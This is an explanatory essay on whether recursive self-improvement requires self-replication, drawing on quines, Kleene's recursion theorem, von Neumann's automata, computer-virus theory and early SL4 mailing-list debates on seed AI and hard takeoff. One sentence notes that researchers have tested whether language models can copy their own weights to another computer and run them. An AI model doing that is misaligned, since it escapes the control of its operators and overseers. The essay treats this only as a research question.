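# Self-Replication in Software and Whether Recursive Self-Improvement Requires It

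## Copying, changing and improving: the terms and the question

In software, self-replication means that a program produces a working copy of itself. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system makes itself better, including better at making further improvements. Both involve a program acting on its own code. Writers on the future of AI care about RSI mainly because some expect it to make machines far more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly. Whether a system must be able to copy itself to achieve RSI depends a good deal on how the two terms are defined, and three very small programs are enough to clarify most of the definitions.

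### Three small programs

The first program prints its own text. In the programming language Python it fits on one line:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

Running this line of Python prints the same line, character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, meaning that it prints its own source code without reading it from a file. It does this by containing a description of itself and using that description twice. If someone saves the output and runs it, it prints itself again. This is an example of self-replication, in which a system produces a working copy of itself, given a suitable environment. The quine needs a Python interpreter and somebody to save and run its output, much as a virus needs a cell. Every copy is identical to the first, so the program doesn't improve from one generation to the next.

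The second program overwrites one of its own instructions. It is stored in a row of numbered memory cells, with one instruction in each. Cell 3 holds "add 1 to the counter". Cell 4 holds an instruction that writes "add 2 to the counter" into cell 3, and cell 5 sends the machine back to cell 3. The counter goes up by 1 on the first pass and by 2 on every later pass. This is self-modification, which means that a system changes its own program, whether or not the change makes it better. The program never makes a second copy of itself. We also can't call the change an improvement, because the counter has no stated purpose. The program would still have modified itself if cell 4 had written gibberish into cell 3 and caused a crash.

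The third program sorts long lists by cutting them into blocks, and its code contains a number that sets the block size. Now and then it doubles that number, times itself on the same list at both settings, and keeps the faster one. If blocks of 64 items take 90 milliseconds, blocks of 128 take 70, and blocks of 256 take 85, the program settles on 128. This is self-improvement, which is self-modification that raises the system's performance by a stated measure, in this case running time. If blocks of 128 also used twice the memory, the same change would make the program worse as measured by memory use.

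The sorting program still falls short of RSI, which is self-improvement that also raises the system's ability to make further improvements. Its routine of doubling and timing does not change. A faster sorter does finish its timing trials sooner and so tunes itself a little more quickly, but the routine adjusts only one number and cannot improve it beyond 128. For RSI, the program would also have to improve the routine, for example by finding a better rule for choosing what to try next and then using that rule to search for a still better one. Some writers call tuning by a fixed routine weak self-improvement, and improvement of the routine itself strong self-improvement.

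By these definitions, all RSI is self-improvement and all self-improvement is self-modification, so RSI requires self-modification. Self-replication is separate, since the quine copies itself without changing and the sorting program improves itself without making a copy. Whether RSI requires self-replication is still an open question, because RSI requires more than the sorting program does, and meeting that extra requirement might involve copying.

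### What "prerequisite" can mean

Someone who calls self-replication a prerequisite for RSI may mean that it is logically necessary. On this reading, no possible system could improve itself recursively without being able to copy itself, just as nobody can be a widow without having married. A single coherent counterexample would refute this claim, even if it were a machine too expensive for anyone to build.

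Or they may mean that copying is necessary in engineering practice. It is logically possible to edit the only copy of a running program, but few programmers would do it, because one bad edit could destroy the program along with its ability to undo the edit. If every workable route to RSI required a precaution such as keeping a backup, copying would be a practical requirement but not a logical one. Refuting this claim would require a machine that somebody could build, rather than an imaginary one, and the claim might well hold for one generation of technology but not the next.

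Their weakest possible claim is that copying came first. Computer viruses were spreading copies of themselves by floppy disk in the 1980s, when no program came close to RSI. But that order is easy to explain, since one line of Python is enough to make a copy. It doesn't show that RSI requires copying, just as aeroplanes don't need bicycles even though bicycles came first and the Wright brothers made them for a living.

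The ability to copy is easily confused with actually copying. A system that understands its own source code well enough to rewrite it could presumably also write it out unchanged. If that holds for every system capable of RSI, then the ability to copy is a necessary condition of RSI. It might still be only a by-product. Anyone who can translate a novel can also copy it out by hand, but copying it out is not a stage in learning to translate. People who say "prerequisite" usually mean a step on the way, which is a stronger claim than a necessary condition.

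A sufficient condition guarantees the result. Self-replication is not sufficient for RSI, because a quine reproduces its own code without improving it. People do confuse necessary and sufficient conditions, and in this field the mistake could have serious consequences. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a 2001 message to the mailing list SL4, Eliezer Yudkowsky listed the steps by which he hoped to build a self-improving AI, the subject of his design document "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (GISAI). He used the term "hard takeoff" for the case in which an AI has begun to improve itself without significant further human input and does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. He wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but added, "The problem is that I don't know if they're necessary."

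Yudkowsky's concern was safety. He argued that even if human thought depends on some component X, programmers who have not yet built X into their AI cannot conclude that a takeoff is impossible, because AIs have many advantages that humans lack. By the same reasoning, an AI's inability to copy itself would rule out a takeoff only if self-replication were logically necessary for RSI, rather than just the usual route to it. Yudkowsky's milestones run from getting the parts to work in isolation, through forming symbols and deliberate thought, to an AI that rewrites itself in machine code. Copying is not among them, and he does not discuss replication.

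### From Good to SL4

The idea behind RSI is older than the name. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of 28 publications by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), quotes Good's central claim that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His machine designs other machines that are better than itself, so it need not copy itself or, on a strict reading, even modify itself.

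Yudkowsky gave the idea a more definite shape with the term "seed AI". In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) defended his claim to have invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Rob Harris, whom he was answering, had seen the term on a philosophy list some months earlier and taken it for a flashy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, including self-copying programs. Yudkowsky allowed that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented the term and "made it mean something completely different". So the two ideas were already getting mixed up in 1999, though Yudkowsky, at least, considered them distinct. When Harris asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything, Yudkowsky pointed him to a section of his design notes.

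Yudkowsky's later wording put improvement at the centre. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published as a book chapter in 2007) defines a seed AI as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The LessWrong entry adds that the AI rewrites its code without human intervention. None of these definitions mentions copying.

The 1999 exchange took place on the Extropians list, an email list that the Extropy Institute ran for people who expected technology to bring advances such as indefinite lifespans and nanotechnology. Its members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post announcing a new interface to the archive. In the spring of 1999, Yudkowsky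 started a smaller list for people who wanted to help bring about the Singularity, their word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *LIST: Singularitarians* that he would approve each subscription himself.

SL4, a further offshoot, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which relies on the list's index by date. (A history page on LessWrong has Yudkowsky creating the list "around 2001", which is too late.) The name stands for Shock Level Four, the level for the most startling ideas on Yudkowsky's scale of future technologies. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". People were soon using the scale for whatever fascinated them, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How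 many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, protested that he had meant it to measure what a person could take in stride. Someone at level two should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair".

In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member of the SL4 mailing list recalls that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human thought, was the big topic there, and that whether it would be safe or dangerous by default was an important part of the debate. The member is unsure which well-known people belonged to which list, so surviving messages are a better guide. On 27 February 2002, Yudkowsky replied to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about the varieties of self-modification in *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002). Christian Szegedy (2002) joined the same thread from a University of Bonn address, and Samantha Atkins (2002) disagreed with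 Eugene Leitl about how complex a system one person or a team can build.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described the SL4 list as a moderated "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over "rehashing the basics". A page from SL4 itself describes the chat room as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the list, and mentions a considerable overlap with the people in the Extropy Institute's room. Because the list discouraged basics, posters had little reason to explain what they meant by a word such as "self-modifying", which makes the archive harder for later readers to understand.

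Some of them also set out to build self-improving AI. In July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Timelines, its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

SL4 faded gradually. In 2011 a subscriber proposed formally shutting it down, to a mixed response. That October, *Online Community Aging* (2011) charted monthly postings on four declining lists, including SL4, and found that some discussion continued, though much less than before. The messages are still available online. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Richard Ngo (2021) asked for a readable copy. One helper downloaded every message from the list's own site into a single 128-megabyte file, which crashed a web browser. Wei Dai, a member of the Extropians list,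 hosts another copy of the SL4 archive on his website, along with an index to the Extropians messages.

### Definitions that still differ

By 2026 "recursive self-improvement" was one of the few terms in Cunningham's survey that writers on the subject shared, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Yudkowsky's seed AI is a single system that reworks itself. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an early version of an AI designs an improved version of itself, which designs a better one, and so on. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, writing in June 2026, reserve the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In the same month Clark called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

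Whether RSI requires copying depends on which of these definitions is used. A seed AI could in principle edit itself in place, as the sorting program does, so it would take a separate argument to show that it must copy itself. Favaro and Clark's definition includes the power to build systems and requires a second system to be built. But a successor (a system that an earlier one builds to take its place) need not resemble its maker, so building one is not the same as copying. An AI that builds a successor may also leave its own program unchanged, so this counts as self-improvement only if the "system" is the whole line of versions. On the prosaic definition, a laboratory improves, along with its staff, computers and models. It can run many copies of a model without copying itself.

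Economists have drawn the line between copying and improving differently. In a 2023 paper on growth, quoted by Cunningham, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek say that machines can "self-replicate" once production is fully automatic, and "self-improve" once research and development is. They expect fully automatic production alone to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research and development as well would accelerate this transformation, but might not produce it by itself. Trammell and Korinek thus treat the two abilities as separable, but they are describing the replication of productive machinery, which takes materials and energy, whereas a quine needs only an interpreter and somewhere to put its output.

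## What a program needs in order to copy itself

A machine that builds copies of itself seems at first to need an impossible set of plans. Moshe Sipper and James Reggia (2001), in *Scientific American*, compared the problem to asking an architect for a perfect blueprint of his or her own studio. The blueprint is in the studio, so it has to include a picture of itself, which has to include a smaller picture, and so on without end. If the architect leaves that space blank, the builders can put up a second studio, but it will have no blueprint, so nobody will be able to build a third.

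Putting a photocopier in the studio solves this problem. The blueprint then covers everything in the room except the blueprint itself. When the builders have finished, they copy the blueprint on the new photocopier and leave the copy in the new studio. Nobody has to draw a blueprint inside the blueprint, because a photocopier can duplicate a sheet of paper whatever is on it. The blueprint is a self-description, which is a stored account of a system that is complete enough to rebuild the system from. The builders follow it as instructions, and the photocopier copies it without interpreting it.

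### A quine, line by line

A quine avoids the regress in the same way. This one, from the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, takes two lines of Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign when Python fills the gap.

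The second line fills the gap and prints the result. In Python, `s % s` inserts the template `s` into its own gap. Because the gap is marked `%r`, Python puts quotation marks around the inserted text and writes its line break as `\n` again. The output therefore begins with `s = ` and the quoted template, which together make up the program's first line, followed by a line break and the second line, `print(s % s)`. This avoids the regress because the template contains only a two-character mark where its own text should go.

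*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives a version in English. It consists of the instruction "Print the following statement twice, the second time in quotes", followed by the same instruction in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instruction will reproduce the whole text.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene published the general principle in 1938, before anyone had built an electronic computer. In plain words, his recursion theorem is that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, puts it more exactly. Let A be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other data w. Then there is a program R such that, for every w,

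```
R(w) = A(⟨R⟩, w)
```

where ⟨R⟩ is the text of R. In other words, R does with w alone whatever A would do with w and a printout of R. If A would run for ever on those inputs, so will R. Logicians usually number their programs instead of writing them out. In the notation of Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, for every computable function f there is a number z such that {z}(x) = f(z, x), where {z} is the program with number z.

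The proof is short. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program. The new program has two steps:

1. Run M on M's own text, and call the output r.
2. Run A on r and w.

Now give F its own text as input, and call the program that comes out R. In R, step 1 reads "run F on F's own text, and call the output r". Running F on its own text produced R, so r is the text of R, and step 2 runs A on the text of R and w. As in the quine, the same text is used in two ways, here as the program that runs and as its input. Kleene's own proof took only two lines. According to Moschovakis, when students asked Kleene how he had found it, he said he had just "fiddled around" with one of his assumptions.

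If A simply outputs its first input, R is a quine, but A can be any program. R could count the characters in its own code, search it for mistakes, or compare it with a file and output "That's me!" if they match, which is one of Fenner's exercises. R must first compute its own text, because no program starts out with it. The lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course adds that this works even when neither the programming language nor the operating system has a built-in way to access the code.

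A program meant to improve itself can easily obtain its own source code, but knowing what to do with it is much harder. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to prove that no program can find, for every program, the shortest one that does the same job. Suppose such an optimiser existed. We could then write a program R that obtains its own text, measures its length, and runs the optimiser on one program after another until it returns a program longer than R. R then behaves exactly like that program. But R is shorter, so the optimiser did not return the shortest program that does the job. The theorem doesn't rule out shortening a particular program, but full access to its own code doesn't guarantee that a program can find the best version of itself.

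### A machine in a tank of parts

A quine only prints text. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine. The book contains lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death and published in 1966. Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it could pick up and join. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from an earlier set of talks. Four handle signals, and the other four are a girder, a welder, a cutter and a muscle.

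The machine has three working components and a description:

- The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X and builds X from the floating parts.
- The copier, B, takes any description and duplicates it, whatever it describes.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in turn, attaches a copy of the description to the finished machine, and cuts the two loose.
- The description, I(X), is a chain of girders with or without a side piece at each joint, which amounts to a string of ones and zeros.

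Sayama (2007), in *On Self-Replication and the Halting Problem*, writes the functions of the constructor and the copier in symbols:

```
A + I(X)  →  A + I(X) + X
B + I(X)  →  B + I(X) + I(X)
```

With the controller added, the machine A + B + C can take a description of X, build X, and attach a copy of the description to it. If X is A + B + C itself, the machine builds another A + B + C and gives it a description of A + B + C, so the offspring can do the same.

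Von Neumann insisted that this is "not a vicious circle", although the description covers the machine that reads it. He had defined A and B before he chose any particular X, and had defined C to work for every X, so he was free to let X be the combination of all three. He also pointed out that the combination can reproduce itself, although none of the three can do so alone.

Von Neumann thought a machine could copy itself directly, part by part, without using a description, but that this would be harder. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones the copier has already dealt with. A description in the form of a chain is easier to follow because it has a beginning and an end. In his view, any process that copies an object has to arrive at a description of it along the way, so it is simpler to start with one.

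In Sayama's version, the machine follows the description first and then copies it. In the 1949 lectures, the copying comes first because the constructor uses up the description as it reads it. The argument works with either order, as long as the machine both follows the description as instructions and copies it without interpreting it. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, and Sipper and Reggia note that von Neumann drew the distinction several years before molecular biologists did.

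The double use explains why the next generation inherits some changes and not others. If we add a comment, `# hello`, to the end of the Waterloo quine's second line, the program still runs but prints the quine without the comment. If we instead put the comment just inside the closing quotation mark on the first line, the output has `# hello` in both places, and so will every later generation. Offspring don't inherit a change made only to the working part, but a change to the description reaches them twice because the program both follows the altered description and copies it.

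Von Neumann worked out the same thing for his machine. He added a device, D, that plays no part in reproduction, and included it in the description. If an accident damages A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce. A change to the description of A, B or C produces an offspring that is probably sterile. But if the change is to the description of D, the offspring has a different device, D′, and can still reproduce and pass D′ on. He thought most random changes would be fatal, but some would be heritable. He cared about this because he wanted to know whether machines could build machines more complicated than themselves.

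Von Neumann's constructor can build anything it has a description of, which is far more than self-replication requires. In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped that ability and designed a replicator that occupies 86 squares of a cellular automaton, a grid in which every square changes according to its neighbours by the same fixed rules. In Sipper and Reggia's account, instructions such as "go three squares ahead, then turn left" travel round a loop until they reach an arm at one corner, where the rules duplicate them. One copy continues round the loop, while the other goes down the arm and directs the building of a new loop. Reggia and his colleagues later reduced a loop to five squares, but even replicators this small use their description twice, by copying it and by following it as building instructions.

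### How much of the work the environment does

Sipper and Reggia describe an even smaller example, a grid with a single rule: a square becomes a plus sign if exactly one of its four neighbours is a plus sign, and otherwise becomes empty. One plus sign turns into four, and each of those spreads in the same way. But the rule does all the copying, and the plus sign itself does nothing. Von Neumann had warned of something similar when he discussed which parts to put in the tank. He said that "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it" if the parts are already as capable as living organisms.

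The definition of self-replication allows for a suitable environment, so it must exclude things that the environment merely copies. One rough test is to scramble the thing's contents and see whether copies still appear.

A file does not copy itself when the operating system copies it. The copy command works equally well on a shopping list, a film or a string of random characters, so the file contributes only the pattern to be copied. In von Neumann's terms, the file is a description and the operating system is the copier.

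The same goes for an AI model when an operator copies its weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, but the model did not make them. The company's engineers and their software did, and they would have copied random numbers just as faithfully. The weights do nothing until other software loads and runs them, much as a description is useless without a constructor. A model would be replicating itself if it found its own weights, copied them to another computer and started them running, and researchers have since tested whether language models can do this.

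A quine passes this test, because scrambling it stops the copies. But the Python interpreter does much of the copying, since it handles the printing and the gap-filling. An extreme example is a program that William Sommerfeld, a ninth-grade student, pointed out in 1981. According to Freitas and Merkle, it ran on a Commodore PET home computer and consisted entirely of `1 LIST`. In BASIC, the language of that machine, `LIST` displays whatever program is in memory. The program displays itself only because the designers of BASIC had already written the part that does the copying.

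A computer virus looks for other programs on the computer, inserts a copy of itself into each, and arranges for that copy to run when somebody starts the infected program. It relies on the computer to read and write the files, and on an unsuspecting user to start the program. Unlike a quine, a virus is allowed to read its own text from the disk. On an ordinary computer, the stored program is both the working machine and its description, so software often doesn't need the separate chain that von Neumann's machine carries.

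Fred Cohen gave viruses a formal definition in the 1980s, which Spinellis (2002) restates. It concerns a machine M that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. A string of symbols v is a virus for M if, whenever M begins in its starting state at the first symbol of v, the following holds:

- at some later time there is a string v′ elsewhere on the tape, not overlapping v; and
- M wrote v′ at some moment in between.

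The new string can differ from v, as long as both belong to a set of strings that produce one another in this way. So the definition covers viruses that change as they spread.

A claim that a program copies itself is incomplete unless it specifies the machine the program runs on. Cohen proved that any finite string of symbols is a virus for some machine. He also proved that there are machines on which every string is a virus, and others on which none is. Even when the machine is specified, there is no general way to check the claim, because Cohen showed that no method can identify every virus correctly. In Sayama's summary of the proof, if a perfect detector existed, someone could build it into a program that copies itself only when the detector classifies the program as harmless, and the detector would then be wrong about that program.

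The last hard case is a crystal. A salt crystal in strong brine grows by adding layers that repeat its pattern, and if it breaks, each piece keeps growing. The brine supplies all the material, but the crystal's surface determines where new atoms settle, so the crystal passes the scrambling test. Von Neumann conceded that growing crystals reproduce themselves by any naive definition, "yet nobody is willing to award them the distinction". He suggested also requiring heritable mutations. A crystal has no description to alter, and a stray atom in one layer doesn't usually reappear in the next. The quine meets this stricter requirement, as the comment in its first line showed.

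According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get complex automata that could solve real problems. The stricter requirement makes sense for that purpose. It also makes sense for self-improvement, because a system can improve through its copies only if they preserve the changes it makes.

### Counting bits

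If a two-line program can copy itself, copying must be much easier than thinking. Freitas and Merkle tried to put numbers on the difference by comparing how many bits it takes to store a replicator and an intelligence. Their figures include these:

| What is stored | Bits |
|---|---|
| Simplest software replicators | 16 to 808 |
| A "true intellect", in a claim attributed to Marvin Minsky | 1 million |
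| Human genome, with repeats and non-coding regions squeezed out | under 100 million |
| What a person can consciously recall | 1.6 billion |
| Microsoft Windows, 2003 release | 24 billion |
| A human brain, at one bit per synapse | 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion |

The low and high ends of the range for replicators match the two-byte program `1 LIST` and a 101-byte quine in C. Minsky's million comes from Carl Sagan, who quoted him in the 1970s. Minsky told Freitas and Merkle that he didn't recall saying exactly that, and his own later estimate was a few hundred megabytes, or a few billion bits. But even if a million is right, they argue, replicators are three to five orders of magnitude simpler than intelligences.

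They concluded that "replication appears to be a rather simple activity when compared to intelligence". They expected engineers to build useful replicators long before anyone built an AI, and thought a replicator would be unlikely to contain an AI unless its designers made that a main aim. They cited the history of life as support. The first replicators may have appeared only about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, while human-level intelligence took at least another 3.5 billion years.

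Bit counts are a poor measure of difficulty, however, because they depend on how the work is divided between the program and its environment. The two smallest replicators in the comparison do the same thing, but the C version is fifty times the size of the BASIC version because BASIC has a command for the task and C doesn't. Cohen showed that for any string, however short, there is some machine on which it replicates.

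The two sides of the comparison also measure different things. The figures for replicators give the length of a set of instructions, while most of the figures for intelligence estimate what a brain holds after years of learning. Freitas and Merkle count the genome as the description of a replicator, but it also guides the growth of a brain that can learn. The instructions for a human intelligence therefore also come to less than 100 million bits, although the womb, family and school must provide the rest of what it needs to develop.

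The size of something is a poor guide to how hard it is to make. By these figures, Windows is larger than everything a person can consciously remember, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent than a person. A short program may be very hard to find, and by Fenner's theorem, no general method can find the shortest one.

The conclusion is still right, and there is better evidence for it than the bit counts. Programmers have written self-copying programs in more than fifty languages, often for fun. By May 2003, Norton AntiVirus recognised 63,791 computer viruses, according to Freitas and Merkle. Viruses are typically a few kilobytes long, and spreading requires no understanding of the code they copy.

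## What counted as self-replicating or self-modifying on SL4

Unlike a virus, the seed AI that people discussed on SL4 would have to understand its own code. They argued about how much of itself it would have to rewrite, and whether editing a high-level part of the program counted for as much as editing the underlying source code.

### Three stages, August 2001

In "Milestones for GISAI", posted on 5 August 2001, Yudkowsky grouped the steps towards a seed AI into three stages. In the first, the programmers build general intelligence. The AI already modifies itself, but unintelligently. Simple rules of thumb improve other rules of thumb in the background, as in the earlier program EURISKO, and the AI doesn't deliberate about the changes. Its first thoughts are "choreographed", meaning the programmers choose a thought in advance and debug the general machinery until it produces it. Later, the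 AI's thoughts take over many of the jobs of small pieces of code written in Flare, the programming language he had in mind for the project. He guessed that the AI could be taught tic-tac-toe around then.

In the second stage, the AI uses its general intelligence to modify itself. It comes to understand its own design, and eventually it stops relying on Flare and writes its own machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly. Yudkowsky called this "the drop into machine code" and expected the programmers' work to look more like teaching from then on. In the third stage, the AI's skills, especially in design, rise to human level, or it acquires more computing power, until it reaches the Singularity.

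On this plan, the AI modifies itself from the beginning, and its understanding of the changes it makes grows over time. Yudkowsky warned his readers not to define a hard takeoff as whatever happens when an AI starts modifying its own code or completes the second stage, though a takeoff might begin at either point. The warning is useful because a program's first edit to itself is easy to see but doesn't have to lead to improvement. The counter program in the first section edited itself on its first pass and never improved.

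He guessed that a takeoff would come after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equalled a human. For safety, though, he wanted people to assume that it could begin in the first or second stage. He therefore insisted that the structure of the AI's "Friendliness", his term for its safety and good intentions, be complete before the AI either wrote its own machine code or became significantly creative in modelling itself.

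### Goertzel's three brains, February 2002

By the following February, the thread "Seed AI milestones" had turned to the question of how one kind of self-modification differs from another. Goertzel had already offered a breakdown into possibilities A, B and C, which he conceded was crude. He then tried again with three brains, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply of 27 February:

- **The human brain.** Its low-level learning algorithms and ways of representing knowledge are fixed, but it learns and modifies higher-level ones.
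- **An "uber-brain".** It can also adjust its own workings, for example by adding new neurotransmitters or changing how its neurons conduct signals.
- **A self-rebuilding brain.** It can reconstruct itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with entirely different structures.

Yudkowsky thought the human brain corresponded to weak self-improvement, or learning, and the uber-brain and the self-rebuilding brain to strong self-improvement. The difference between the latter two seemed to him to be that the uber-brain consciously modifies cognitive content and the self-rebuilding brain consciously modifies source code.

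He supported this by contrasting weak and strong self-improvement. His examples of the weak kind were human evolution and the growth of human culture. In both, an already powerful outside process works on a growing store of material without becoming more powerful itself. Natural selection built increasingly complex genomes but kept working in the same way. People have accumulated knowledge, which makes further knowledge easier to acquire but hasn't altered the hardware of their brains. Both processes were roughly exponential. Yudkowsky cautioned against expecting the same of an AI that improves its own improving process, because its progress could be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

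His match between the two schemes isn't exact. Goertzel sorted brains by how deep their changes can go, while Yudkowsky's distinction depends on whether the improving process gets better. A student who discovers that testing herself works better than rereading her notes will learn faster from then on, though her neurons follow the same rules as before. Part of her improving process has improved, which Goertzel's description of the human brain allows. Conversely, an uber-brain that added a neurotransmitter at random would change itself at a low level and probably become worse. Depth may still matter if a system eventually runs out of useful shallow changes.

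### Szegedy's objection

Less than half an hour after Yudkowsky's message, Christian Szegedy objected to the whole comparison. He thought Goertzel had confused the material a mind runs on with the mind's abstract structure, and he saw no difference in principle between one reasonably rich material and another. He argued that almost any reasonably complex system is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough time and memory. One universal machine can imitate another step by step, as a laptop does when it runs games written for a 1980s home computer. By this argument, a person with enough paper and time could work out everything a self-rebuilding brain would think, and the two would differ only in efficiency.

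Szegedy therefore wanted Goertzel to describe some relevant tasks precisely, choose a measure of efficiency, and show that the three kinds of self-modification differ by that measure. He doubted that anyone could do it. Proving that one system is slower than another in principle requires a lower bound, a running time that no program for the slower system can beat, and for most tasks and systems this is almost impossible to establish. Szegedy said he was no expert in complexity theory, the study of such bounds, but he thought he would have heard if anyone had succeeded, because the experts would have been excited.

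His argument refutes the idea that a program must rewrite its lowest levels to compute things it otherwise couldn't. But a universal machine runs only the programs it is given, and a self-improving system has to find new ones itself. The computer that runs the sorting program from the first section could also run a program that invents new sorting methods, but the sorting program will never produce such a program.

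Comparing two actual systems doesn't require a lower bound either, since running both on the same task and timing them is enough. A lower bound is needed only to prove that no system of one kind could ever catch up with the other. But Szegedy was right about needing a task and a measure. Without them, we can describe how much of itself a brain can change, but we can't tell whether changing more of it helps.

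### Schemas or source code

Goertzel faced a practical version of this question in his new AI system, Novamente, whose source code was in C++. In a passage that Samantha Atkins quoted the same afternoon, he explained that in its first experiments in self-modification, Novamente would rewrite what his team called "schema", programs that control how the system thinks, and leave the C++ unchanged. Schema were equivalent to programs in Sasha, a high-level language that the team had devised and named after Sasha Chislenko, a collaborator who had died.

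Goertzel expected schemas in the first version to run about a hundred times slower than equivalent C++ programs. The team had a fairly detailed design for a second version, which he believed would reduce the slowdown to a factor of ten or less. He thought the slowdown was worth accepting because Novamente was already very complex, and letting it modify schemas would keep that complexity manageable.

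Eugene Leitl disagreed. He argued that an AI bootstrapping itself needs more computing power, so being relaxed about losing touch with the hardware while designing one sounded "very wrong" to him. He had similarly predicted on the Extropians list the previous July that the seed of a superintelligence would be a number-crunching project that needed a lot of hardware. Thinking well enough to rewrite oneself would take a lot of computing power, he thought, unlike proving theorems or playing chess. He still called Goertzel's plan an interesting experiment and asked to hear how it went.

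Atkins sided with Goertzel. She argued that people, and possibly some layers of a self-modifying AI, need clean high-level tools to think with, and that largely automatic tools can then turn the results into fast code. She had seen many projects fail because people confused these two jobs. She was more cautious about self-modification itself, since even human experts had few reliable methods for improving software and relied partly on artistic judgement. Yet she thought most programs could be made ten times better without much specialised knowledge. She said their owners leave them alone partly because they can't prove that a change won't break something. An AI that edited its only running copy would face the same problem.

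How much the slowdown matters depends on what the rewriting achieves. Sorting a million items by comparing each one with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. A schema that discovered the good method would be about 250 times faster than C++ code using the bad one, even if each step took a hundred times as long. But if the schema only made the old method a little more efficient, the C++ code would be much faster. Leitl also had a point about the search for improvements, because a system that runs ten times slower can test only a tenth as many candidates in the same time.

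Rewriting a schema is certainly self-modification, because schemas are part of Novamente's program. It could amount to RSI if schemas control how Novamente learns new schemas, because each improvement can then help produce the next, even though the C++ code doesn't change. If schemas control only how Novamente solves problems, the C++ code that improves them doesn't itself improve.

### Two attempts at a measure

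Goertzel had told the list that a mathematical treatment of self-modification was possible and that he might get to it "next month". In March, his *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002) gave informal definitions instead. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, the kind of measure Szegedy had asked for, and defined two varieties of self-modification by their effect on it. In "noetic" self-modification, changes in a system's state make it more intelligent. In "dynamical" self-modification, the increase comes from changes in the system's implicit dynamics, the patterns in how it changes over time. Learning the street plan of a city is presumably noetic, while learning a better way to explore cities is dynamical too. Both are self-improvement as defined earlier, since both raise intelligence.

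Goertzel had more trouble with "substructural" self-modification, in which a system changes its basic components. He imagined a person with a brain chip that could multiply 1,757,775,555 by 466,464,444 in a tenth of a second. The chip seems to add something fundamental, but learning a new mental skill also lets a person do things that were impossible before. Goertzel admitted he couldn't find a clear qualitative difference between the two, only one "of extent", which brought him close to Szegedy's position. He still thought that any finite system would eventually reach a ceiling if it only rewrote its schemas and never modified its basic components.

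To formalise the idea, Goertzel proposed treating a computer system as a stack of layers: the hardware, the operating system, the programming language, the AI program and, at the top, the easily changed parts of the AI program. Novamente's schemas belong to the top layer, and its C++ source is one layer down. One can then classify a change by the lowest layer it reaches, without choosing a task or a measure. Goertzel also held that intelligent changes to lower layers tend to produce more noetic and dynamical self-modification. That claim does need measurements, and he reported none. It also isn't obviously true. Translating a whole program into machine code reaches a low layer but may only make the program faster, while a better rule for deciding what to learn can transform a system from the top layer.

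One design in Goertzel's paper supports Szegedy's case better than Szegedy's own argument does. The system's memory holds a "current program", which governs its behaviour, and a "metaprogram", which chooses the current program. The metaprogram records the system's history, searches every program up to some enormous length for a simple one that would probably have achieved the system's goals in the past, and installs the best it finds. With near-infinite computing power, the system could become arbitrarily intelligent. Because the metaprogram never changes, this is weak self-improvement by definition, so with unlimited resources weak self-improvement can achieve whatever strong self-improvement can.

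Goertzel pointed out that this design would take an absurd amount of computation. There are more than 10³⁰¹ possible programs of up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. He concluded that a practical metaprogram would need something much better than an exhaustive search. The design also lets the system change its current program completely, any number of times, without ever copying itself.

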